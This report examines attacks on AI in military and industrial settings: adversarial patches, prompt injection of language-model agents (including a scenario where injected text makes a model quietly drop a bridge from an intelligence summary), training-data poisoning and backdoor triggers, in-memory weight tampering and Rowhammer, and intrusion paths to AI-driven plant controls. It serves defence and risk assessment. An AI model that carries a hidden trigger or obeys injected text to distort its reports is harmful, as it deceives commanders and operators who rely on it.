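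A good patch can also work from farther away. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from a car approaching at about 7 km/h from 20 metres away. The detector detected the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when they held a blank sheet, but missed them completely when the sheet carried the patch.

A military drone may film from kilometres away. Woo and Lee's roof pattern fills about 10,000 pixels if each pixel covers one centimetre of ground, but only about 100 if each covers ten centimetres, which leaves very little room for a design. The attacker could make the pattern bigger, but a brightly coloured sheet the size of a tennis court would itself attract attention.

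These experiments probably also overstate the danger from a single patch in other ways. The researchers often had the model's weights, chose the site and controlled the target. A camera that records 25 frames a second takes 1,500 pictures of a lorry in a minute, and the detector may need only a few good ones. But an army that has captured a drone also has the weights. It can combine a patch with ordinary netting, smoke, bad weather or jamming, which the experiments mostly leave out. It may also need to hide for only a few seconds.

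Almost all the published tests used ordinary cameras. A printed sheet has no special effect on a thermal camera, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, records the shape under it. To fool those sensors, an adversary has to change the target's heat or outline. A decoy can do this even if the adversary knows nothing about the model. For example, the model may label a dummy launcher with a heater inside as a real one. An adversary can also jam satellite navigation or dazzle a camera, which leaves the model with less information. There are few public measurements of how recognition models behave under such interference. The white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) still lists jamming and false signals among the next steps for testing.

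### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said it started a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) because of the gap between the laboratory and the battlefield. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of these attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. The programme's page, DARPA's *SABER*, adds that nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the risks remained largely unknown.

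SABER funds a red team, a group that plays the enemy. The team will combine physical objects, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare, first against a self-driving off-road vehicle and then against a drone, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

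The plan addresses two weaknesses of the published research. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about its targets, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. The team must also consider several sensors, including cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle and ordinary and thermal cameras on the drone.

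Bastian's slides score the red team's effectiveness, *R*, as

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the *θ*s are weights that add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal, an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h (*P* = 0.6), *T* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.4. Then *R* is 2. If a better attack cuts the speed to 6 km/h, *R* rises 25% to 2.5, more than the 20% improvement DARPA wants by the third experiment. But *R* also rises to 2.5 if the speed stays at 12 km/h and the red team reduces the attack's cost to *C* = 0.1, so a commander would want to see the three components separately.

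DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet. It awarded BAE Systems a contract on 1 February 2026, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts the contract's value at $3.9 million. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The plan allows four months for preparation and nine for each exercise, so if work began in February, the last ground-vehicle experiment would fall in early 2027 and the drone experiments would follow.

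The ground vehicle's driving software comes from another DARPA programme, RACER, which finished its final tests and was ready to move to military units in January 2026, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*. Those tests showed that the vehicles could cross rough ground without satellite navigation, but not how they behave when someone is trying to deceive them. The software's developers declared it ready before SABER's red team had its contracts.

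### How prompt injection works

Language models are vulnerable to a different attack, prompt injection, in which someone who controls part of the input writes instructions there. A model that summarises reports receives its owner's instructions and the reports as a single sequence of tokens. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to follow only the owner's instructions. But the marks are just more input, and the model only learns a tendency to follow the owner, which the right wording can overcome. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights and isn't limited to tiny changes to a genuine report.

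Models used in intelligence work are unusually exposed to crafted inputs because adversaries write much of the material, which may include intercepted messages, captured documents and social media posts. Isolating the network does not protect a model from hostile text that analysts bring in themselves.

Armed forces want language models for this sort of reading. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists American projects, including a June 2025 contract with OpenAI to develop agents for combining intelligence and supporting decisions. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching files or sending messages, so a successful injection can affect those actions as well as distort its answer.

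### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

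Attacks that worked on well-defended models transferred best to other models. The 44 injections that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An adversary who wants to attack a military model it can't query would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant public model available. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

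The contest gave attackers advantages that a foreign intelligence service would rarely have. They could see the whole conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger and got immediate feedback. But they had only one turn to succeed, and most were competing for a share of $40,000.

Newer models are much better at resisting prompt injection. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, single attempts against agents that operate a computer succeeded 18–20% of the time for Opus 4.6, 12–14% for Sonnet 4.6 and about 0.4% for Mythos Preview.

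The same notes report a benchmark of 14 models, on which a single attempt against Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 45%. The difference suggests that a few situations are vulnerable and most resist no matter how often the attacker tries. This helps defenders if they can find the vulnerable situations first. Attacks on the least resistant model, a version of Gemini, succeeded within 100 attempts 76% of the time.

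Progress hasn't been steady. Anthropic reported that its later Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark, but Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections. The two findings could both be true. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use, so it did worse than one of its predecessors. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported large gains in resistance to injection, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later release, also found an improvement.

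Comparisons between companies are less reliable. The security firm Gray Swan, which ran the contest, has an automated attacker called Shade that inserts injections into 85 recorded agent sessions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Shade learned its methods against Claude models, so the results it gives for other companies' models may not be comparable.

### An injected summary on a commander's desk

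In one contest scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing message in the inbox contained a prompt injection, and the assistant marked an important deadline notice as read and left it out of the summary, which still looked accurate.

In a military setting, suppose a model summarises 40 intercepted messages, three of which mention engineers near a northern bridge. Another message contains text that leads the model to treat messages about the bridge as routine, so the summary leaves the bridge out. The model then drafts courses of action that place the reserves in the south. Staff officers check the draft against the summary and find that the two agree. They have seen no false statement, and the model has not appeared to do anything forbidden.

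Injection is risky for the adversary too, because it doesn't know the military's instructions to the model and can't see whether the injection worked. The injected text also contains what the adversary wants to hide, so an analyst who finds it learns that the bridge matters. A satellite photograph of the engineers might also expose the omission. Injection therefore seems better suited to causing delay and confusion than to a plan that depends on the commander believing a specific claim, at least until the adversary has a good copy of the system to practise on.

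### How well the defences work

Adversarial training adds attacks, labeled with the right answers, to the training data. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, raised an image classifier's accuracy under attack from about 4% to 46%. Its accuracy on normal pictures fell from 95% to 87%, which matters for a system that processes far more normal pictures than hostile ones. Adversarial training also helps language models, but doesn't fully protect them. Participants in the injection contest broke SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta had trained to resist injection.

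Filters try to remove an attack before the model processes it. In the tests of 30 printed patches, two filters, LGS and NAPGuard, stopped a patch that had fooled the undefended detector. Another, PAD, did well on digital images but poorly on real ones, because it mistook people for patches and erased them. A drone using a filter with that fault would miss soldiers even when no patch was present. Filters for text have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences against injections and related attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time, though most were originally reported to let almost no attacks through.

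Using several kinds of sensor helps because an adversary has to fool all of them consistently, but how much it helps depends on what the software does when they disagree. Decoys become more effective if the software reports objects that only one sensor detects, while an object can escape detection by hiding from one sensor if the software requires them all to agree. Sharing data between vehicles raises a similar problem, since one of them may be compromised. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests a method that compares vehicles' reports to find objects that someone has deleted. The method ranked a manipulated case as more suspicious than a clean one 94–99% of the time when three objects were missing, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate fell to as low as 80% when only one was missing, which matters because an adversary may need to hide only one launcher.

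Restricting what a language model may do is the most dependable defence against harmful actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model plans the work from the user's request alone and another reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software controls where the information may go. CaMeL completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks with guarantees against hijacked actions, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. However, its designers acknowledge that it can't stop a document from distorting its own summary. It would therefore give little protection to the commander in the bridge example, because an intelligence summary can be distorted in this way.

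Such limits also conflict with the wish for speed. The US Army's Project Griffin aims to have agents read network sensor data and take defensive action automatically. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, Lawrence (2026) quotes an Army official who worries that vulnerable agents would give adversaries something new to attack. Attackers often choose the names and messages that end up in a network's logs, so these agents will read hostile text too.

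People are good at catching some of these deceptions. Anyone who looks at the drone's video will notice a lorry with a garish square on its roof. But if the software passes on only detections above 0.6, nobody has a reason to look at that frame. Human checks therefore work much better against false alarms than against omissions. Dziemian and colleagues similarly note that records of agents' actions are usually available but too long and complicated for users to inspect properly. A headquarters could ask staff to review a random sample of the frames and reports that its models had not flagged. This would catch some omissions, but it would take up some of the time the models were supposed to save.

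## Altering a model by poisoning, backdoors and changed weights

An attacker who can change a model's weights, or the data that shapes them, can choose in advance which mistakes the model will make. The attacker can try this at many stages of building and using the model. A military recognition model, for example, might start as a public model trained on pictures from the web. A contractor then tunes it on drone footage, shrinks it to fit a small chip, packages it with other people's software and sends it to vehicles as an update. Even after the model is running, an attacker may be able to change the weights in the chip's memory.

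### A launcher with a white square

Suppose a contractor tunes the launcher-recognition model on 20,000 labelled pictures, and an intruder adds 200 pictures of launchers with a white square on the roof, each labelled "bus". Training adjusts the model to reduce its error on all the pictures, including these. Because thousands of other pictures link the launcher's shape to the label "launcher", the model can fit the extra 200 only by letting the white square override the shape. The finished model recognises ordinary launchers but labels any launcher with a white square as a bus. The poisoned data has created a backdoor, and the white square is its trigger.

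In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) reproduce a well-known example from 2017 in which a yellow square made a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They also cite a method that plants a trigger by changing only the labels, so the pictures look normal to anyone who inspects them.

A backdoor's trigger can be much less conspicuous than the printed patches that deceive an unaltered model. Those patches usually look garish because they have to exploit weaknesses the model already has. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger, and might pick a dull square that resembles a repair panel.

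Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because they measure how often the model is right on typical pictures. If the contractor tests it on 10,000 pictures and none shows a white square, a clean model and a backdoored one might both score 95%. Even if ten of the pictures showed a launcher with the square, the score would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. A 95% accurate model's score varies by about 0.2 points between random sets of 10,000 pictures. Testers also cannot try every marking. A four-by-four grid of tiles in eight colours has 8¹⁶ possible patterns, or about 280 trillion, even at a single size and position.

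### Public training data and the 250 documents

Developers train large language models on text from the web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make the biggest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

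The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data. This was true when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German and when the researchers poisoned tuning data.

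An APT could easily publish 250 documents, but getting a useful result from them would be much harder. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. However, the developer might filter out the documents, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the safety training that commercial models receive, and the earlier studies they cite are inconclusive. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that quietly drops reports about one bridge might need many more examples. Frontier models are also much larger than the ones in the experiment.

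A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish could be useful in a war. An adversary could put the trigger in radio messages that it expects the other side to intercept, making the model that summarises them useless at a time of its choosing. But it would have to plant the poisoned documents long beforehand, without knowing which army would use the model or whether the backdoor would still work.

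### Tuning data, and a backdoor that clean data strengthens

Tuning data is a better target for a state that wants to affect a particular military model. The datasets are smaller, fewer people handle them, and the attacker can aim at the exact task the model will do. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often gather such data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, though they add that researchers have studied less how practical this is. The theft from Mercor, a data supplier, shows that outsiders can get into such companies. A poisoner would also need to change files, but an APT that has spent months inside a contractor's network may well be able to do that.

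An adversary might influence the training data without breaking into any system, because drones film the adversary's own vehicles. If it painted white squares on its buses for a year, analysts would correctly label them as buses, and the model might learn to associate the square with buses. This is conjecture, and the attack would probably be weak, since a model can recognise a bus from its shape and ignore the square.

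Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which poisoned data had little effect until they added clean data. A contractor that trained a test model on each delivery of outside data, and looked for strange behaviour before mixing the data with its own, would miss such poison.

One experiment by Clarke and colleagues closely resembles the launcher example. They took a small network that reads handwritten digits and tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then misread 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they carried the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the rate was at most 0.3%. Adding the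 same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the increase did not come from the amount of data alone.

The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean pictures. The clean pictures spread the backdoor to digits that nobody had poisoned. In a military system, poisoned pictures of launchers could also hide marked tanks and radar vehicles once the contractor added enough clean pictures of launchers.

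Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, which contained no German, and the copy never answered in German. After they added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Tuning on 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time.

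Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether German goes with number lists or with Michael. Clean lists without Michael settle the matter. They describe this with a simple formula:

*S* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *N*))

*S* is the share of the poisoned behaviour that appears when the trigger is present. *P* and *N* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones to 1 if they are the same kind of task. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, *S* is about 3% with no clean data or with unrelated clean data, and about 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The 3% and 76% are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues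 chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the match isn't strong evidence for it.

The results come from small models and from poison that the researchers built themselves. The number-list attack also relied on the poisoned lists coming from a copy of the model being tuned. If a contractor tuned a public model, an attacker could meet that condition by downloading the same one. Defenders should test the model trained on the full mixture as well as the separate deliveries. Removing names, templates and tags that mark where data came from also helps. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. A white square in a photograph of a lorry is harder to remove, especially if contractors don't know that it matters.

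### Downloaded models, software and updates

A contractor that starts from a downloaded model inherits whatever the publisher, or someone who reposted the model, put into the weights. An attacker may not need training data. Smith and Ingram cite research in which simple changes to the weights made face-recognition systems fail only on chosen people.

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The models exploited Pickle, a common file format that can run code when someone opens the file. Similar models were still appearing a year later. A format that stores only numbers removes this danger, but the numbers may still contain a backdoor.

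Attackers can also change a model's behavior by tampering with the software around it. The malicious PyTorch package of 2022 stole data, but a similar package could instead alter how a program prepares pictures for the model, for example by changing their brightness. The model would then make mistakes even though its weights were intact. In August 2026 Nvidia fixed a serious flaw in its NemoClaw software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). Researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's own machine, and make a lasting change to a model's behavior.

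Attackers can also exploit the compression used to fit a model onto a drone. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after someone rounds the weights to fewer bits. They did this by choosing weights that rounding would shift in a harmful direction. A contractor that tests only the full-precision version would approve such a model.

An attacker who controls the update server could send an altered model to a whole fleet. If vehicles accept only signed updates, the attacker also needs the signing key or control of the system that uses it. That is difficult, but a state could do it. In 2023, a Chinese group used a stolen key to forge Microsoft logins.

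### Changing the weights while the model runs

A computer runs a model by loading its weights from a file into memory. An attacker who changes the weights in memory leaves the file unchanged. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes a report by the security company Eclypsium that calls this an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the weights that produce the answers.

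何's *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two demonstrations by Eclypsium. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a person with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. An altered forecast is particularly troubling for intelligence staff because a probability that is somewhat too high doesn't look like a malfunction.

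The attacker in these demonstrations needed control of a highly privileged part of the computer. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, writes that any one of many hardware components might provide that control. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), Nvidia worked with the company on the research, but an Nvidia spokesperson said that strong memory protections block this kind of attack. Both companies sell security products, so each has an interest in its account. Both accounts can be true if many operators haven't turned the protections on.

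A malicious software library may be an easier route, since the program that runs the model loads the library itself. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) tested a Python module that rewrites a model's weights in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They argue that security tools built to watch the main processor miss these changes. They too sell a product that detects them.

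#### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker without such privileges may still be able to damage the weights through a hardware weakness called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. If a program reads certain rows very rapidly, charge can leak from the row next to them and flip bits there, changing data that the program has no permission to write.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000. They produced only eight flips across the four sections of memory they attacked, but a single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56–80%. For example, flipping the highest bit of the exponent in a weight of 0.5, stored in the usual 16-bit format, changes the weight to 32,768.

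That attack worked only with the card's error correction switched off, and Nvidia recommended switching it on. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed that this isn't enough. On four models of workstation card, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. Error correction can repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two, but three can go undetected. With it on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour. After four days of preparation, they could also use the remaining errors to take control of the host computer within minutes. *GPUBreach* (2026) had already shown that bit flips could let an attacker read and write GPU memory at will. An attacker with that access can write chosen weights instead of relying on random damage.

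Flips can also plant a backdoor. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) reports doing this in two small image-recognition models held in a computer's ordinary memory. The trigger worked close to 90% of the time, and accuracy on normal pictures stayed above 83%. Clean versions of those models usually score a little above 90%, so a new accuracy test might reveal the damage. But the attack happens while the model is running, after most operators have finished testing.

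All the GPU attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same card as the model. GPUThor also produced no bit flips in some newer workstation cards or in the high-bandwidth memory it tested, the type used in large data-centre chips, so large commercial models seem safer from this attack than a model on an older workstation at a headquarters. On a drone, an attacker who can run programs could probably find an easier way to change the weights. Rowhammer is most useful to an intruder who has an ordinary account on a shared machine and can't reach the model's files.

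### What an APT would need

The ratings below are judgements about a defence supply chain.

| Point of attack | What the attacker needs | Would an APT have it? | Would checking the weight file catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Material that a developer will collect | Yes, but with little control over the result | No |
| Tuning data | Write access at a contractor, or a recruited labeller | Often | No |
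| Downloaded base model | A convincing upload, or the publisher's account | Often for public models, rarely for commercial ones | Only if the change came after signing |
| Software libraries | A malicious package, or a developer's account | Often | No |
| Update channel | The update server and usually the signing key | In a priority operation | Yes, unless the attacker can sign files |
| Memory, through privileged software or hardware | Control of a trusted component | In a priority operation | No |
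| Memory, through bit flips | A program running on the same vulnerable chip | Sometimes on shared workstations, rarely elsewhere | No |

Tuning data looks like the most attractive target for attackers. Poisoning it gives them precise control over the model's mistakes, contractors tend to be less well protected than the networks they supply, and the poisoned model arrives with a valid signature.

### Records, staging and signatures

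A defence department can start by recording which data went into each model, who labelled the data, which base model and software the contractor used, and who converted the result. This provenance record doesn't detect poison, and a supplier can falsify it. It is mainly useful after an intrusion. If investigators learn that someone broke into a labelling company in March, they can find every model that has used the company's work since then.

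Outside data and models should then go to an isolated staging network. Staff there can scan files for malicious code, convert them to formats that store only numbers, and run the model where it can't reach anything important. They can also have a second team relabel a random sample of the data. If 1% of the pictures carry false labels, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance drops to 26%. In either case, the second team still has to recognise that the label is false. Relabelling doesn't help against poison like the German number lists, which contain no visible error.

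Once a model has passed testing, the department can sign it. A program calculates a hash, a short number derived from the file's contents. Changing even one of a billion weights produces a different hash. The responsible official signs the hash with a private key, and each vehicle or server uses the matching public key to check the file before loading it. Publishing a hash without a signature gives much less protection, because an intruder who can replace the file on a server may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it.

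Signatures reliably detect changes made to a model file after signing, provided the signing key is safe. They can't detect poisoning that happened before signing, because the signed hash was computed from the already poisoned file. Converting a model to run on a drone changes its hash, so whoever converts it has to test and sign the new file. The software that prepares the model's inputs needs its own signature.

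The computer can periodically recalculate the hash of weights already in memory, though an intruder who controls the system may be able to fake the result. Administrators can also watch for a sudden increase in corrected memory errors, which may reveal a Rowhammer attack, but on the cards that GPUThor attacked, the error counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### How reliable backdoor detection is

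Smith and Ingram recommend scanning models for backdoors with specialised tools, but give no detection rates. For each label, a common type of scanner searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to pictures, makes the model apply that label to most of them. If a small square is enough for "bus" while every other label needs a pattern covering half the picture, the model may have a backdoor.

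Scanning a model for a backdoor trigger can work well when the trigger is a small, fixed marking. It works less well if the trigger is spread across the picture, depends on two conditions at once, or affects only one type of vehicle. Small patterns can also fool clean models, so scans produce false alarms. Language models are harder still to scan, because the trigger could be almost any phrase, name or topic.

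Phrases that resemble a trigger can help testers find some backdoors but not others. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was an instruction that asked the model only to pass a grading program. A similar instruction that the model had never seen brought out part of the hidden behaviour, with up to 10.7% of answers misaligned, compared with 15.7% for the real trigger and 5% for an untrained model. But Souly and colleagues' backdoored models mostly behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger.

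In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and other cryptographers proved that, if standard digital signatures are secure, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. Testing a model's answers therefore cannot certify that it is free of backdoors, though a defender who can inspect the weights may have a better chance of finding one.

Because backdoors are rare, most of the models that even a good scanner flags will be clean. Suppose two of 1,000 models contain a backdoor, and the scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will flag about 52 models, of which only about two will have a backdoor. Investigating all 52 may be worthwhile for weapons, but a department can't reject everything the scanner flags. A skilled attacker can also test a backdoor against the same scanner before delivering it, so 90% is an optimistic detection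 rate against an APT.

Detection is fairly good for malicious code and altered files, uncertain for crude backdoors, and poor for well-designed ones. A clean scan is weak evidence that a model is safe, and knowing who trained it and on what data is more useful.

Retesting after each update can still catch some changes that scanning misses. The testers should use the exact version that will run on the vehicle, after conversion, and keep their test pictures from the contractor. They can paste many different markings onto pictures of launchers and check whether the labels change more than they did in the previous version. They can also compare the model with one that a different supplier trained on different data, since an attacker would have to poison both to hide the same launcher. An analyst can then look at the pictures on which the two models disagree. Using two models costs roughly twice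 as much, and it helps only if the suppliers don't share a base model or a labelling company.

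## AI in power, water and other industrial control systems

In a power station or waterworks, a model's output can open a valve without a person checking it first, whereas a deceived or altered model in a military headquarters misleads people, who may still notice the mistake. The harm an intruder could do through a model in a plant depends on where it runs in the plant's network and on what else can stop the equipment.

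### The layers of a plant network

Engineers often describe these networks with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's equipment into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance with the NSA, the FBI and security agencies from six allied countries, gives examples of AI at each level.

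| Level | Equipment | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves and breakers | Usually none, but the sensors supply training data |
| 1 | Controllers that each regulate one process | Small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a safe state |
| 2 | Control-room screens and supervisory software for one process | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
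| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings | Fault prediction and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | The company's office networks | Language models and agents for planning and paperwork, and analysis of data copied out of the plant |

Many plants also have a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone, between levels 3 and 4 so that office computers don't connect directly to plant equipment.

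On the upper levels, a person can usually catch a model's mistake before it affects equipment. If a language model in the offices drafts a bad maintenance schedule, a planner has to approve it before anyone switches off a pump. Under direct control, a model on a level 2 or 3 server sends set values straight to the level 1 controllers without that approval.

### AI already running in plants and control rooms

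Large grid operators mostly use AI for forecasts and paperwork. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools that the Texas grid operator was using. One forecasts the charge left in grid batteries and the demand from large flexible customers, and the other flags unusual movements in market prices. ERCOT considered language models promising as support for staff but too unreliable for critical uses without expert oversight.

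California's grid operator coordinates outages for much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or power lines out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes language-model agents there that check over 500 of the next day's outages in under eight minutes each night. Human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system, so the account is likely to be favourable.

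The California system has also taken on more work. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described it as a pilot in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* quotes an explanation that the system pointed staff to relevant documents and was "not really doing predictions". Its agents now also monitor critical outages and raise alerts. If an agent failed to flag a conflict between two repairs, a reviewer might approve both and leave the grid with less spare capacity than anyone realised.

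Some industrial plants already let AI control equipment directly. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2023) announced that a chemical plant had formally adopted its AI after the software had run a distillation column for almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several AI agents were controlling the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained them by trial and error in a simulator and gave them control in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas), and operators intervened manually much less. The agents work through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. Yokogawa doesn't explain how separate those functions are from the control system, which would matter a great deal if an intruder got in.

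The largest deployment is probably in South Korean waterworks. K-water, the state water company, uses AI to control eight treatment processes and has extended the system to 43 plants (Shin, 2025, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*). One process adds coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together and settle. The software reads the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity, sorts the water into one of ten types, predicts the dose needed and adjusts the equipment. It updates its prediction every one to five minutes, while an operator working from laboratory tests needs over half an hour to respond to a sudden change. The software uses fairly simple statistical methods, not language models.

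Leaders of AWWA, the American water industry's association, visited K-water's Hwaseong plant and reported that AI runs the major treatment processes there. But operators struggled to understand the reasons for the AI's recommendations and so were slow to trust it, according to MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026). MakinaRocks, a Korean AI company, is adding a language model to explain the recommendations, on servers that don't need an internet connection. The word "recommendations" suggests that staff still approve at least some of the changes.

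It is hard to tell how common such systems are. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* grades grid-control products by how fully their makers have built in AI, but the laboratory has not tested the makers' claims and warns that marketing may overstate them.

### From an office computer to a valve

An APT that wants to interfere with coagulant dosing at a waterworks that uses AI in this way might start by using a stolen password to enter the company's office network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes how such a group can then reach the plant. If the office and plant networks share a directory of user accounts, an administrator's stolen credentials, like those Volt Typhoon took from American utilities, may work on both. Other groups have entered through a supplier's software update or a poorly protected remote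 connection.

On level 3, the intruder may find the historian and the server that runs the model. The intruder could then falsify the readings the model receives, poison its training data, or change a set value on its way to the controller. The controller would probably accept the change, because most plant networks don't check who sent a command. If false readings made muddy water look clear, the model would reduce the dose and more dirt would reach the filters.

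A second sensor could expose the deception. K-water's dosing model also uses the cloudiness of the water after settling, which would rise as the dose fell. An intruder would have to falsify both readings and keep them consistent with each other as the weather and the river changed.

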